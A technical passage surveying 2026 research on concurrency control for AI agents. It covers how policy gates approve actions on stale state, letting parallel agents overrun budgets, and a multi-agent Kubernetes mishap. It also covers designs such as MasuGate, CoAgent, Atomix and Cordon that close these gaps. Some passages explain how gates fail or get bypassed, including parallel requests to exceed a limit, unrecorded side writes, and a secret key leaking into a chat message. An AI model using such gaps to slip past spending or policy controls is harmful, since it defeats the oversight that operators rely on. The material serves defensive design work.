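Suppose a gate reads state D and correctly finds that the invariant would still hold after action W, in state D + W. If other actions change D to D′ before W takes effect, the result is D′ + W, which the gate never checked. The on-call rule failed in the same way. A gate that does nothing after approving an action offers even less protection by itself than snapshot isolation, because it also leaves the tool behind it to handle conflicts between writes.

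A stricter check on each action does not by itself stop allowed actions from breaking a limit together. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes AI systems that come with a proof of safety. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. One application, described in the overview *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, is a "gatekeeper" that stands between people and a potentially dangerous system and lets only provably safe actions through. A later defence of the approach, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, treats the same three parts as the approach's common architecture.

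Such a proof covers concurrent actions only if the world model includes them. If the model describes one action with nothing else changing, the verifier proves the equivalent of {I} T {I}, which means that the action preserves I when it runs alone. A gatekeeper handling two requests at once could then prove each safe from the same starting state, even if the two actions together break the limit.

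The world model could instead include everything other agents might do in the meantime, like the rely condition in a rely-guarantee proof. But near a limit, this makes the gate refuse too many requests. If one credit remains and any other agent might spend it first, no proof exists that the next payment is safe, so the gate has to refuse every request and the credit stays unspent. Some later designs give the gate control over the shared state. *AID-Guard* (2026), for example, stores authorizations and reservations in a database and checks the expected state before each commit.

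### Two transfers from a nearly spent budget

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives a minimal example. A team may spend up to 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, one from account x and the other from account y. The policy denies a transfer if it would bring the total spent in the last 24 hours above the limit.

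| Time | Transfer 1 (account x) | Transfer 2 (account y) | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gate reads 9, computes 10 and allows | | 9 |
| 2 | | gate reads 9, computes 10 and allows | 9 |
| 3 | takes effect | | 10 |
| 4 | | takes effect | 11 |

In a serial run, the gate would read 10 for the second transfer, compute 11 and deny it. Peng and Wu call the failure stale authorization, meaning that the system acts on an "allow" decision after the state that justified the decision has changed. (The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) uses the same phrase for something else, an access token that outlives the consent behind it.)

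The two transfers change different accounts, so comparing the accounts they write reveals no conflict. But each transfer changes a total that the check on the other has already read, so anti-dependencies run in both directions, as in write skew.

A stale decision can also be harmless. If the team had spent only 5 credits, the two transfers together would bring the total to 7. Similarly, Alice and Bob can both leave without harm if a third doctor stays on call.

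A database could have prevented the overrun if each check ran in the same transaction as its transfer. The isolation level needed depends on how the database stores the total. If the total is a sum over transfer records, only serializable isolation prevents the overrun, as in the job-task example. If the total is a single number in one row, snapshot isolation is enough.

Neither protection works in the arrangement that Peng and Wu criticise. There, the application reads the total, passes it to a policy engine with the request, and starts the transfer only after the engine returns "allow". The read ends before the transfer's transaction begins, so the database has no record that the transfer depends on it. Even if the database ran the two transfers one after the other, at its strongest isolation level, the team total would still reach 11.

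### Approvals that go out of date

If the gate includes a human reviewer, the gap between check and action is much longer. In Peng and Wu's version of the example, the team has spent 9 credits when the first transfer goes to a manager for approval. While the manager is deciding, the second transfer brings the total to 10. If the system then carries out the first transfer because the manager approved it, the total is 11, even though the manager's decision was correct for the figures in the original request.

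The longer a review takes, the more likely another request is to arrive before it ends, and the formula for overlapping web requests gives the probability. If requests against one budget arrive independently at an average of one an hour, and each review takes an hour, the chance that another request arrives during a given review is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. If each review took 20 milliseconds, the chance would be about 1 in 180,000.

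Security researchers call the general problem a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark of 66 user tasks to study it in AI agents, where an agent checks something, such as a file, that changes before the agent uses it. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes follow-on work that found the same gap in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites, because a page can change after an agent plans an action and before it acts.

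That is evidence that checks go out of date outside the laboratory, but it concerns one agent and a changing page. In the budget example, the gate itself allowed both changes, so a gate that recorded its own decisions would have had enough information to stop the second.

### Tests of the budget rule

Peng and Wu ran the two-transfer example on a PostgreSQL database. One version evaluated the policy and then made the transfer, with no coordination between requests. Another passed the current total to Cedar, a policy engine, and made the transfer if Cedar allowed it. In each version, both transfers went through.

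They then sent 256 transfers against one budget that had room for 50 and repeated the test with five random seeds. The uncoordinated version committed 79.4 transfers on average, and the version with Cedar committed 80.8. Their worst runs had 30 and 31 stale decisions, respectively. A global lock around each check and transfer, a hand-written database transaction, and MasuGate, the system Peng and Wu propose, each committed exactly 50 transfers and denied 206.

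The overrun depends on how many requests have passed their check but not yet taken effect when the budget runs out. Suppose c clients each handle one request at a time. Once the total includes the 50th transfer, every new check fails, so only requests that have already passed can still go through. The client that made the 50th transfer has no request pending, so at most c − 1 requests can go over the limit. Peng and Wu used 32 clients in several other tests. If they did so here too, the largest possible overrun was 31, and the observed overruns came very close to that. Adding clients would raise this maximum, but sending more requests through the same clients would not.

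Cedar applied the rule to the total it received, which was accurate when the application read it, so the result does not indicate an error in Cedar's evaluation. Any policy engine would fail in the same position unless something else protected the total until the transfer took effect.

### A simulated purchasing department

The second test compared two products for governing agents, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) and Omnigent. Peng and Wu simulated 256 purchasing workflows without using a language model. The workflows were run by 32 clients for 8 teams that bought 16 kinds of item. Each workflow chose an item, went through the policy checks, waited, and then recorded the order and its cost. The wait was one second for the 20% of workflows that needed approval, and 50 milliseconds for the rest, to simulate an agent's reasoning.

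Three limits could fail: a user's daily cost, a team's budget and the stock of an item. Peng and Wu set the starting values close to the limits. The busiest user could afford two more workflows and the busiest team had room for one more order. The averages over five seeds were:

| System | Committed workflows | Valid | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGT | 71.6 | 59.0 | 12.6 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 41.4 |
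| MasuGate | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 |

About 18% of AGT's commits and 38% of Omnigent's were therefore invalid. In Omnigent's worst results, eight users, all eight teams and one item ended beyond their limits. Approvals did not prevent this. Omnigent created an average of 20.8 approvals per run, and the basis for 19.2 of them no longer held by the time the workflow committed. AGT created an average of 14.2, and the basis for 2.6 of them no longer held.

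AGT never exceeded a user's daily cost limit, but in every run it left one team and one item beyond their limits. Its cost control checks the remaining amount and deducts the charge in a single step, before the wait, so other workflows can't spend the same money. This is much like a reservation. For team budgets and stock, AGT's policy engine returned its decision first and the database changed later. The agents, requests and delays were the same for all three rules, so the delay between the check and the database change is the likely cause of the failures.

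These figures don't show how often either product would fail in ordinary use. Peng and Wu designed the workload to cause collisions, with half of the traffic aimed at busy teams and items, and they compared their own system with particular versions and configurations of the others. A different integration could put AGT's or Omnigent's decision and the database change into one transaction. Peng and Wu describe the workloads as controlled benchmarks rather than records of deployed systems.

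### A canary deployment with a faulty image

The transfer tests used scripts and a numerical limit. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure between two agents run by a language model, with no gate and no numbers involved.

The agents worked on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a group of machines. A Kubernetes deployment specifies which packaged program, or image, to run and how many copies. A faulty update had put the wrong image on three deployments, called geo, profile and reservation. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the correct image. Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo. A canary is a second deployment that receives a small share of live traffic as a trial. Agent B's instructions were to read geo's current image and create a deployment called geo-canary with the same image and no running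 copies yet.

The events happened in this order:

1. Agent A lists the deployments and finds three with the wrong image.
2. Agent B reads geo's image, which is still the faulty one.
3. Agent B creates geo-canary with that image.
4. Agent A restores the correct image on geo, profile and reservation.
5. Agent A checks its work. The new canary appears in the list, but the agent judges it to be outside the incident it was asked to fix.
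6. Both agents report success.

The cluster now has a canary with a faulty image. Nothing raises an alarm, because the canary has no running copies until the next release sends traffic to it.

Either serial order would have avoided this. If agent A had gone first, agent B would have copied the repaired image. If agent B had gone first, agent A's search would have found the canary as a fourth faulty deployment. With P for the condition "has the wrong image", agent A as transaction 1 and agent B as transaction 2, the relevant part of the history is

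    r1[P] r2[geo=faulty] w2[insert geo-canary to P] w1[geo=correct]

Agent A's search missed a deployment that agent B then added, and agent B read an image that agent A then replaced, so the history has an anti-dependency in each direction. Agent A wrote only to existing deployments and agent B wrote only a new one, so their write sets do not overlap and first-committer-wins would not have stopped either agent. Lyu and colleagues point out that a common precaution, telling parallel agents to work on separate sets of files, fails here for the same reason. The agents already wrote to separate objects, but each acted on information that the other's write then made out of date.

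Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently, because each step was correct when the agent took it. This is convincing for the first four steps but less so for the fifth, because agent A could see the canary at the end and a more thorough agent might have looked at its image. Still, a final check can only catch changes made before it runs. If agent B had read geo's image early and created the canary after agent A finished, agent A could not have found it.

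The trace also shows that making each tool call atomic would not be enough. The result would have been the same if each call had run with nothing else happening in the cluster. The serial order here has to apply to the whole task, from the first search to the last repair.

Adding a gate might not have helped either. Lyu and colleagues identify the rule that the canary must have the same image as geo. When agent B creates the canary, both images are faulty and the rule holds, so a gate would allow it. The rule first fails when agent A repairs geo, so a gate that checked the result of every call would block the repair, even though agent A's full task, run alone after agent B's, would fix both deployments and leave the rule true. Eswaran and colleagues had met the same difficulty with half-finished bank transfers.

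The canary was one of ten test cases, each run ten times. Without coordination, only 13% of the runs ended in a state that matched either serial order. This figure, too, reflects how Lyu and colleagues chose the cases. They started from benchmark tasks that were independent of one another and wrote a conflicting second task for each by hand. The test shows that language-model agents do fail when their tasks conflict in this way, but it doesn't measure how often such conflicts arise in practice. Their remedy, CoAgent, notifies an agent when another agent changes something it has read.

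### Limits of the correspondence

The database argument protects a limit only if every change that affects the limit goes through the gate. Peng and Wu state this condition for their own system, which does not cover direct database writes, administrative scripts or other tools unless they follow the same coordination. Suppose the team has spent 9 credits and an administrator pays 1 more by hand without recording it. The gate reads 9 and allows a transfer of 1, so the real total is 11 even if the gate handles its requests one at a time.

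*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets similar conditions for a different method, which rejects an action if the information behind its authorization has since changed. The method works only if no action can bypass the check and the record of the current state is accurate. AGT's cost control has a similar limitation because it keeps its count within one process. Peng and Wu had all workflows share a single instance, but two instances with a limit of $1.00 each could together let the same user spend $2.00.

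These overruns can happen without any intent to exceed the limit. The scripts in the transfer test had no goals, and both agents in the Kubernetes trace were trying to follow their instructions. A single agent can cause the same overrun by sending two requests in parallel. Intent can affect how often overruns happen, because an agent that wanted to exceed a budget could send many requests at once, as the Flexcoin thief did. But a gate that keeps each check valid until the action takes effect protects the limit whether or not the agent intends to exceed it, provided the agent cannot bypass the gate.

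**Rules that leave out the total.** A serial order preserves only the limits that the gate checks. Peng and Wu contrast the daily budget with a simpler policy that denies any single transfer above 10 credits. That policy reads only the request, so its decisions cannot become stale. But an agent can make a hundred transfers of 10 credits, one after another, and spend 1,000 with every transfer allowed. If the harm lies in the total, someone has to write a rule about the total and give the gate access to that total. Telling the agent in its instructions to stay within a budget is not a substitute, because nothing enforces the instruction when an action takes effect.

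The harm can also involve information rather than money. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads application logs that contain a secret access key, then sends a summary of the failures to the team's chat channel. Reading logs, running commands and notifying colleagues are each reasonable in such a task, but together they can put the key in the message. Enforcing serializability would not prevent this, because there is only one agent and its steps already run in order.

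Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows with risks of this general kind. Without protection, all 45 carried out an action that broke the policy. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time and missed the other 31 or detected them only afterwards. The team reconstructed those defences itself, so a vendor's version might do better.

They also give a general reason for the misses. If a gate receives the same information for a harmful sequence and a harmless one, for instance because it receives only the final chat message, it must either allow both or block both. Kung and Papadimitriou's limit on schedulers had a similar basis, but here reordering the steps would not supply the missing information. The gate would need a record of where the contents of the message came from.

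The correspondence also assumes that each check works from accurate information about the state. Suppose the team's reported spending omits a pending card payment, so the gate reads 9 when the true figure is 10. It allows a transfer of 1, and the total rises to 11, over the limit of 10, with no other request in progress. In transaction terms, the program is incorrect because {I} T {I} is false even when it runs alone. A gatekeeper that requires proofs can fail in the same way. If its world model omits a way in which an action causes harm, the verifier can prove that action safe, and running the actions one at a time does not correct the error.

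## Concurrency control for AI agents

Running AI agents one at a time would have prevented both the faulty canary and the budget overrun, but it loses the time that agents save by working in parallel. In 2026 several research groups adapted database locking and validation for agents. Both methods needed changes because they were designed for short transactions whose effects the system can hold back or undo.

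### Long tasks, wide reads and live effects

An agent's task can last minutes or hours, most of it spent on the model's own computing. A lock that a database transaction would hold for milliseconds can therefore block other agents for minutes. Lyu and colleagues note that agents also search whole code repositories and list everything in a cluster, so a write almost anywhere can conflict with something an agent has read.

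Many agent tools act on live systems. Optimistic validation keeps writes private until commit, but an agent can't privately test a change to a running cluster. Under locking, breaking a deadlock means undoing writes that have already taken effect.

Lyu and colleagues tested both methods on the ten pairs of conflicting tasks that included the canary. With two-phase locking, runs averaged 0.81 deadlocks and were only 1.04 times as fast as running the two agents one after the other (serial execution). With optimistic validation, runs averaged 0.95 aborts, were 0.93 times as fast as serial execution, and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge. Agents with no coordination ran about 1.5 times as fast as serial execution, so better coordination could not have made them much faster than that.

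The canary case shows how both locking and validation lost time. Under locking, both agents read widely at the start and took read locks on everything they read. Agent B could not create the canary because the new deployment fell within the range that agent A had locked. Agent A could not repair geo because agent B had a read lock on it. The system aborted agent B, which had to wait for agent A to finish before redoing its work. Under validation, agent B had listed the whole cluster, so all three of agent A's repairs conflicted with its reads, although only the repair to geo mattered. Agent B had to discard about 32 seconds of work as a result.

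### Telling the agent what changed

A database restarts a whole transaction because the program can't determine whether a change matters to it or which of its steps to repeat. A language model may be able to do both. Lyu and colleagues therefore propose CoAgent, a system that notifies an agent when something it has read changes and leaves the agent to repair its own work.

If notifications are the only control, agents can keep revising their writes forever. In one example, one agent sets x to half of y while another sets y to half of x. If both items start at 8, both agents read 8 and write 4. Each is then notified that the value it used has changed, so both write 2, then 1, and so on.

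CoAgent prevents this by giving each agent a rank at launch, which fixes the serial order in advance. Each agent receives notifications only about writes by lower-ranked agents. If the agent that sets x has the lower rank, it writes 4 and stops. The other agent learns that x is 4, sets y to 2 and stops. Running the agents one at a time in rank order would give the same result.

The full protocol works as follows:

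1. Each tool call declares which objects it reads and writes. If a tool's effect can be undone, the tool saves what it needs for that before it acts, such as the configuration it is about to replace.
2. A read returns the value that fits the agent's place in the order. It includes the writes that lower-ranked agents have made so far and leaves out those of higher-ranked agents. CoAgent takes this value from a saved copy or a recorded output. If it has neither, it undoes the higher-ranked writes, and the agents that made them decide whether to repeat them.
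3. A write takes effect immediately. If a higher-ranked agent has already replaced the object's whole value, CoAgent only records the lower-ranked write. If the higher-ranked write built on the earlier value, CoAgent undoes it, applies the lower-ranked write and then restores the correct order.
4. If the write changes something that a higher-ranked agent has read, that agent receives the new value before its next step. It can then keep, change or withdraw the work that depended on the old value.
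5. A tool with no way to undo its effect, such as one that makes payments, has to wait until every lower-ranked agent has committed.
6. An agent can commit only after it has dealt with all its notifications.

In the canary run, agent A had the lower rank, so its task came first in the chosen order and it did not need information about the canary. When agent A repaired geo, CoAgent sent agent B the new image. Agent B checked geo again and corrected the canary with one command, 6.4 seconds after the repair.

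| Method | Time | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | faulty |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | correct |
| Optimistic validation | 63.7 s | correct |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | correct |

Across all ten cases, CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as serial execution, but it used 1.15 times as many tokens and was correct about 5% less often. In 5 of the 100 runs, the agent received the notification but misjudged whether it mattered.

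Those five failures are outside CoAgent's guarantee. Lyu and colleagues prove that the result is serializable if each agent would succeed when run alone, acts only through declared tools and responds correctly to every notification. A database doesn't need the last assumption, because it enforces the order whatever the program does. The tests used an inexpensive model, and the researchers expect stronger ones to make fewer mistakes. With 5 failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. That may be acceptable for a canary that an engineer can fix later, but it is too high for a spending limit that must always hold.

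Requiring agents to use declared tools is also demanding, because they often work through a command line, where a single command can read or change almost anything. CoAgent uses a second agent to build declared tools on request. The second agent can inspect the system but not change it. Over 71 cluster-management tasks, it built 25 tools. Twelve of them changed the cluster, and all 12 had a working way to undo their effects.

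### A correctness condition for gates

A gate can enforce a limit without relying on the agent's judgment. Peng and Wu define what such a gate should guarantee, and call it policy-state serializability. The policy state is the data that the rules consult, such as a team's spending, and it is usually a small part of the database. The guarantee covers every request that the gate has finally allowed or denied. There must be a serial order of these requests in which, with S(i) for the policy state just before request i,

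    decision(i) = the policy's answer to request i in state S(i)
    S(i+1) = S(i) with the effect of request i, if the decision is "allow"
    S(i+1) = S(i), if the decision is "deny"

The effects and the final state must also match what happened. The two transfers that took a team from 9 credits to 11 fail this test because the policy would deny whichever came second.

The order must also respect real time, which ordinary serializability does not require. If one request finished before another began, it must come first. Suppose an administrator uses the gate to cut a team's limit from 10 to 5, and an hour later the gate allows a transfer that brings spending to 8. Putting the transfer first would make both decisions look correct, even though the gate ignored the new limit. Policy-state serializability rules out that order. Requests that overlap can go in either order.

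Peng and Wu's own gate, MasuGate, meets this condition without handling requests one at a time. It uses scopes, which are names for parts of the policy state, such as "team-budget:research". The developers who connect a tool to MasuGate declare which scopes each piece of policy data and each effect involves. MasuGate locks a request's scopes before evaluating the policy and keeps them locked until it has recorded a denial or committed the effect.

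Peng and Wu prove that this approach works under three conditions:

- Policies are bounded programs that read only the request and registered views of the policy state.
- The scopes cover everything that the policy reads and everything that the effect reads or writes.
- Before recording a decision or committing an effect, the system serializes, reserves or revalidates any scopes that overlap with those of other requests.

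The proof orders the requests by when their effects committed or, for denied requests, when the system recorded the denial. A decision could be stale only if another request's effect changed something the policy had read between the check and the commit. The two requests would then share a scope, and the protection on that scope would have prevented the change during that interval.

Declaring too many scopes is safe but makes some requests wait unnecessarily. If a developer omits a necessary scope, MasuGate can't detect the mistake, and the proof no longer applies. For example, omitting the scope for the team budget would bring back the original overrun.

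To measure MasuGate's effect on throughput, Peng and Wu sent 512 transfers from 32 clients, spread over 16 scopes. When the check and transfer involved no extra work, MasuGate completed 88.9 transfers per second, about 13% fewer than a single global lock. When each transfer took a further 10 milliseconds inside the protected interval, MasuGate completed 86.4 per second and the global lock 52.7. The global lock was slower in this test because it runs all transfers one at a time, whereas scopes make a transfer wait only for others that share its budget.

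A database transaction written by hand for this one rule was slightly faster still, and MasuGate reached 93% of its throughput in the 10-millisecond test. The disadvantage of the hand-written version is that the rule is part of the tool's trusted code. In five sample rule changes, such as adding a limit per agent, developers had to change 22 lines of that code, compared with 4 under MasuGate, where most of the changes were to the policy text.

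### Approvals that wait for a person

Holding a lock while a manager considers a request could block other agents for hours. Peng and Wu compared four ways to handle the wait. In their test, one transfer awaits approval, a second needs the same budget, and 16 others use different budgets.

| Method | 16 unrelated transfers | Competing transfer | Transfer awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock held throughout | wait | waits | commits |
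| Revalidation after approval | commit | commits | denied |
| Hold on the budget's scope | commit | waits, then denied | commits |
| Reservation of the amount | commit | denied immediately | commits |

All four methods keep spending within the limit. Revalidation does so by rejecting a transfer the manager has approved if a competing transfer has already used the money. In a larger test in which a tenth of transfers needed approval, revalidation lost every pending approval, while holds and reservations lost none. This is a worst case because the workload included transfers competing for the same budgets. More approvals would survive in a system with less competition.

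Holds and reservations slowed other work in the larger test. With 64 teams, 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished within the one-second approval period under reservations and 7.5% under holds, compared with 18.0% under revalidation. Peng and Wu attribute the low figures to queueing and database overhead in their prototype.

A reservation works only for a quantity that the system can divide, such as money or stock. A hold can protect any kind of policy state, including a risk score, but competing requests then have to wait. As with escrow in a database, a reservation can also cause the system to refuse a competing request unnecessarily, if the manager later rejects the transfer that the money was reserved for. If the manager never answers, the money stays reserved until the system cancels the request.

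### Which changes should stop an action

A system that checks again at commit still needs a rule for which changes matter. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long et al., 2026) compares two kinds of check. In a version check, each row has a number that increases with every change, and a write succeeds only if the number hasn't changed since the agent read the row. A condition check tests whether the facts that make the action safe still hold. Either check can be part of the same database statement as the write, which leaves no gap between the check and the write.

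Suppose an agent is about to promote a data snapshot to general use, having read that the snapshot is at version 17 and has passed validation. The version then rises to 18. Promoting the snapshot is still safe if an auditor's note caused the change, but not if a failed validation did. A version check blocks the promotion in both cases, while a condition check blocks it only after the failed validation.

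Zheng and colleagues built a test system, ShiftGuard, with 16 operations of this kind on a PostgreSQL database, including restarting jobs, deleting files and granting access. In the main test, a second program changed the data at exactly the moment each method was most vulnerable.

| Check | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
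| Separate check just before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| No change anywhere in the data | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Same row version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Conditions still true | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The completion figures include cases where the other program had already achieved the intended result. The rates also depend on the mix of scenarios, 5 in 11 of which were harmful. Since 5/11 is 45.5%, the separate check stopped none of the harmful changes.

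A second test of the same check gave a very different result. The other writers acted at random times, while each agent paused for up to 0.3 seconds between reading the data and acting. In one of the busiest settings, 66% of writes were unsafe with no check. With the separate check, no setting had more than about one unsafe write in 400. The check ran after the agent's pause, usually well under a millisecond before the write, so random changes rarely fell between the two.

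The 0.2% figure is the better guide to accidental failures under that load. The 45.5% figure shows that the check offers no protection when a change falls between the check and the write, as it might if an attacker tried repeatedly. The 0.2% figure also depends on making the check immediately before the write.

#### The source of the version number

In some designs, the model writes the expected version number into its request. Zheng and colleagues found that this let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of decisions across three small models. For example, an agent might read version 17 but mistakenly write 18. If a failed validation then raises the real version to 18, the numbers match and the promotion goes ahead despite the failure. One of the models, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The other two copied the number more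 reliably, and at most 1.1% of their decisions led to unsafe writes. When the software around the model recorded the number instead, there were no unsafe writes with any of the three models.

#### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A condition check protects only the conditions on its list. Zheng and colleagues tried five harmful changes outside that list, such as an expired approval, and the condition check missed all five. The version check stopped three of them because they altered the row. It blocks more harmless changes than the condition check, but it also catches some dangers the developers forgot to describe.

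The other two changes were in different tables, so they left the row and its version number untouched. In one of them, an agent deletes a file that nothing refers to, while another program adds a reference to it. This is the same write skew that leaves an employee in a deleted department. The researchers tried to repair the check in two ways, at PostgreSQL's read committed level:

| Check before deletion | Reference already committed | Reference being added at the same time |
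|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the file's row | unsafe | unsafe |
| Also a subquery for references | safe | unsafe |
| Lock on the file's row, then a search for references | safe | safe |

Each result was the same in all 100 trials. The subquery fails in the overlapping case because it can read a snapshot taken before the new reference commits. In the version that works, both programs lock the file's row first. The deletion waits until the reference commits, then searches for references in a new statement, which finds the new one. This raised the median time for a deletion from about 2.1 to 2.3 milliseconds.

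The new statement is essential because it lets the search see changes committed during the wait. Under snapshot isolation in PostgreSQL, the search would still use the snapshot from before the wait. The first-committer-wins check would not find a conflict, because the program adding the reference locked the file's row but didn't change it. A team that moved this code up to snapshot isolation could therefore bring the bug back. Serializable isolation would detect the conflict if both programs used it.

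#### What a blocked agent does next

After a serialization failure, a database application should start again from its first read. An agent may simply send the same request again. Zheng and colleagues tested this with changes that had made the action unsafe, so that no retry was acceptable:

| What the agent learned | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with possibly outdated data | 48.2% |
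| The version had changed, with current data | 26.6% |
| A condition had failed, with current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

The gate would block these retries too, so they would not result in unsafe writes. But each retry takes time and gives the check another chance to fail. The test used four small models. Most of the improvement came from sending current data and explaining that a condition had failed.

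### Tasks with several effects

A task with several effects can also fail halfway. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the system should cancel the other bookings and not send the email.

The Atomix system handles each effect according to whether it can undo or postpone it. A hotel booking happens immediately, and Atomix cancels it if the task fails. Changes to local files can wait until the task commits. An email has to wait because it can't be undone, and in the meantime Atomix tells the agent only that the message is queued.

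To commit a task, Atomix first seals it, which means that the task can't add any more reads or effects. It then waits until no earlier task can still affect the same resources. Each task has a number e, and each resource r has a marker called frontier(r). The software that coordinates the agents raises this marker to e only when every task with a lower number that touches r has finished. The sealed task can commit when

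    frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it read or affected

If an earlier task changes something that the waiting task has read, the waiting task aborts and tries again.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 cases in which the task failed and the email should not have been sent. Atomix sent none of these emails, and it sent all 500 in a matching set of successful tasks. A system that relied only on undoing effects sent 400 of the unwanted emails. Two other established methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. Atomix depends on correct labels, and it sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails when the researchers mislabelled the email tool.

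Cordon, the system from Chen and colleagues, holds back more. It applies local changes to a private copy of the files and puts every external action in an outbox. It records which results came from which earlier ones, and checks the whole task before releasing anything. In the example of the secret access key, Cordon can block the chat message by tracing it back to the log that contained the key. It stopped all 45 risky workflows in time.

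That result is less surprising because the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon is designed to catch. The workflows also mostly concern where information goes and who authorised an action. A task must satisfy nine rules before Cordon commits it, but none of them requires everything the task read to still be current. Two tasks could therefore each pass validation against the same old budget total, unless the policy itself rechecked the total.

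*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) extends serializability to information outside the database. Its example is an agent that orders supplies after reading the stock level, a vendor's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval. Any of these can change while the agent is working. The issuer can revoke the certificate without altering the file, so a check that the file is unchanged would still pass.

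Cognitive serializability, the stricter of two proposed guarantees, requires a single point in the serial order at which every value the agent used is still unchanged. The weaker guarantee lets values change if a check registered by the developers accepts the agent's action under the current values and policy. Suppose the agent orders 50 units because 20 are in stock, and a late return raises the stock to 21. The strict guarantee rules out the purchase, while the weaker one can allow it. This resembles the choice between version checks and condition checks.

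Both guarantees require the inputs to stay protected until the order is permanent, so whoever controls the certificate, the policy and the approval must cooperate. They also cover only information that reached the model through trusted software. He and Yu's prototype prevented every anomaly they introduced in tests and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit.

| System | What it delays | What it checks before commit | What it undoes |
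|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | emails and other irreversible effects, and effects it can buffer | that earlier work has finished and the task's reads are current | bookings and other reversible effects |
| Cordon | all external actions, and local changes to the real files | where information came from, and who authorised its use | local changes, by discarding the private copy |
| He and Yu's system | the database change | that inputs are unchanged, or that the change is still acceptable | nothing, since a rejected change never takes effect |

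### Effects outside any database

A payment, an email or a call to another company's service can't be part of a local database transaction. Bernstein and colleagues advise that a cash machine should dispense money only after the withdrawal commits, and the same advice applies here. CoAgent, Atomix and Cordon all follow a form of it by holding irreversible actions until the rest of the task is settled.

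An agent can't leave an action in a queue until the task is finished if it needs the result sooner. For example, it may have to read a supplier's reply before choosing what to order. A developer could split the work into two tasks, one that sends the question and one that places the order. But other agents can then change the budget or the stock between the two tasks, and a guarantee that covers each task separately does not prevent this.

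Holding effects back also can't guarantee that two of them either both happen or both don't. Suppose a task ends with an email to a customer and a payment to a supplier. If the email goes out and the payment then fails repeatedly, the task is half finished. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the tools can prevent this. The email and payment services would both have to support a shared commit protocol, and most services don't. Atomix can only limit the number of attempts, then stop and record which effects happened.

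Undoing an effect is also often incomplete. Cancelling a hotel room may cost a fee, and the hotel may have turned other guests away before the cancellation. The hotel would then have acted on a booking that was later undone, which is the equivalent of a dirty read in a database.

A spending limit is hardest to enforce when a payment's outcome is unknown. Suppose a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits, an agent sends a payment of 1, and the connection fails before a response arrives. If the gate counts the payment as failed and allows another, spending may reach 11, but if it counts the payment as successful, the last credit may go unused.

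Peng and Wu outline a way to handle this but leave it to future work. Before sending the payment, the system would reserve the credit and save a permanent record of what it was about to do. The payment would have an identifying number so that the provider could recognise a repeated request and not pay twice. The credit would stay reserved until the outcome was known, and the system would then spend or release it. Cordon already takes a similar precaution after a crash, when it resends an action that may have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

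This approach keeps spending within the limit as long as every payment goes through the gate, but it depends on the provider to recognise repeated requests and report what happened. If the provider can do neither, someone has to check the account by hand before the team can use its last credit.
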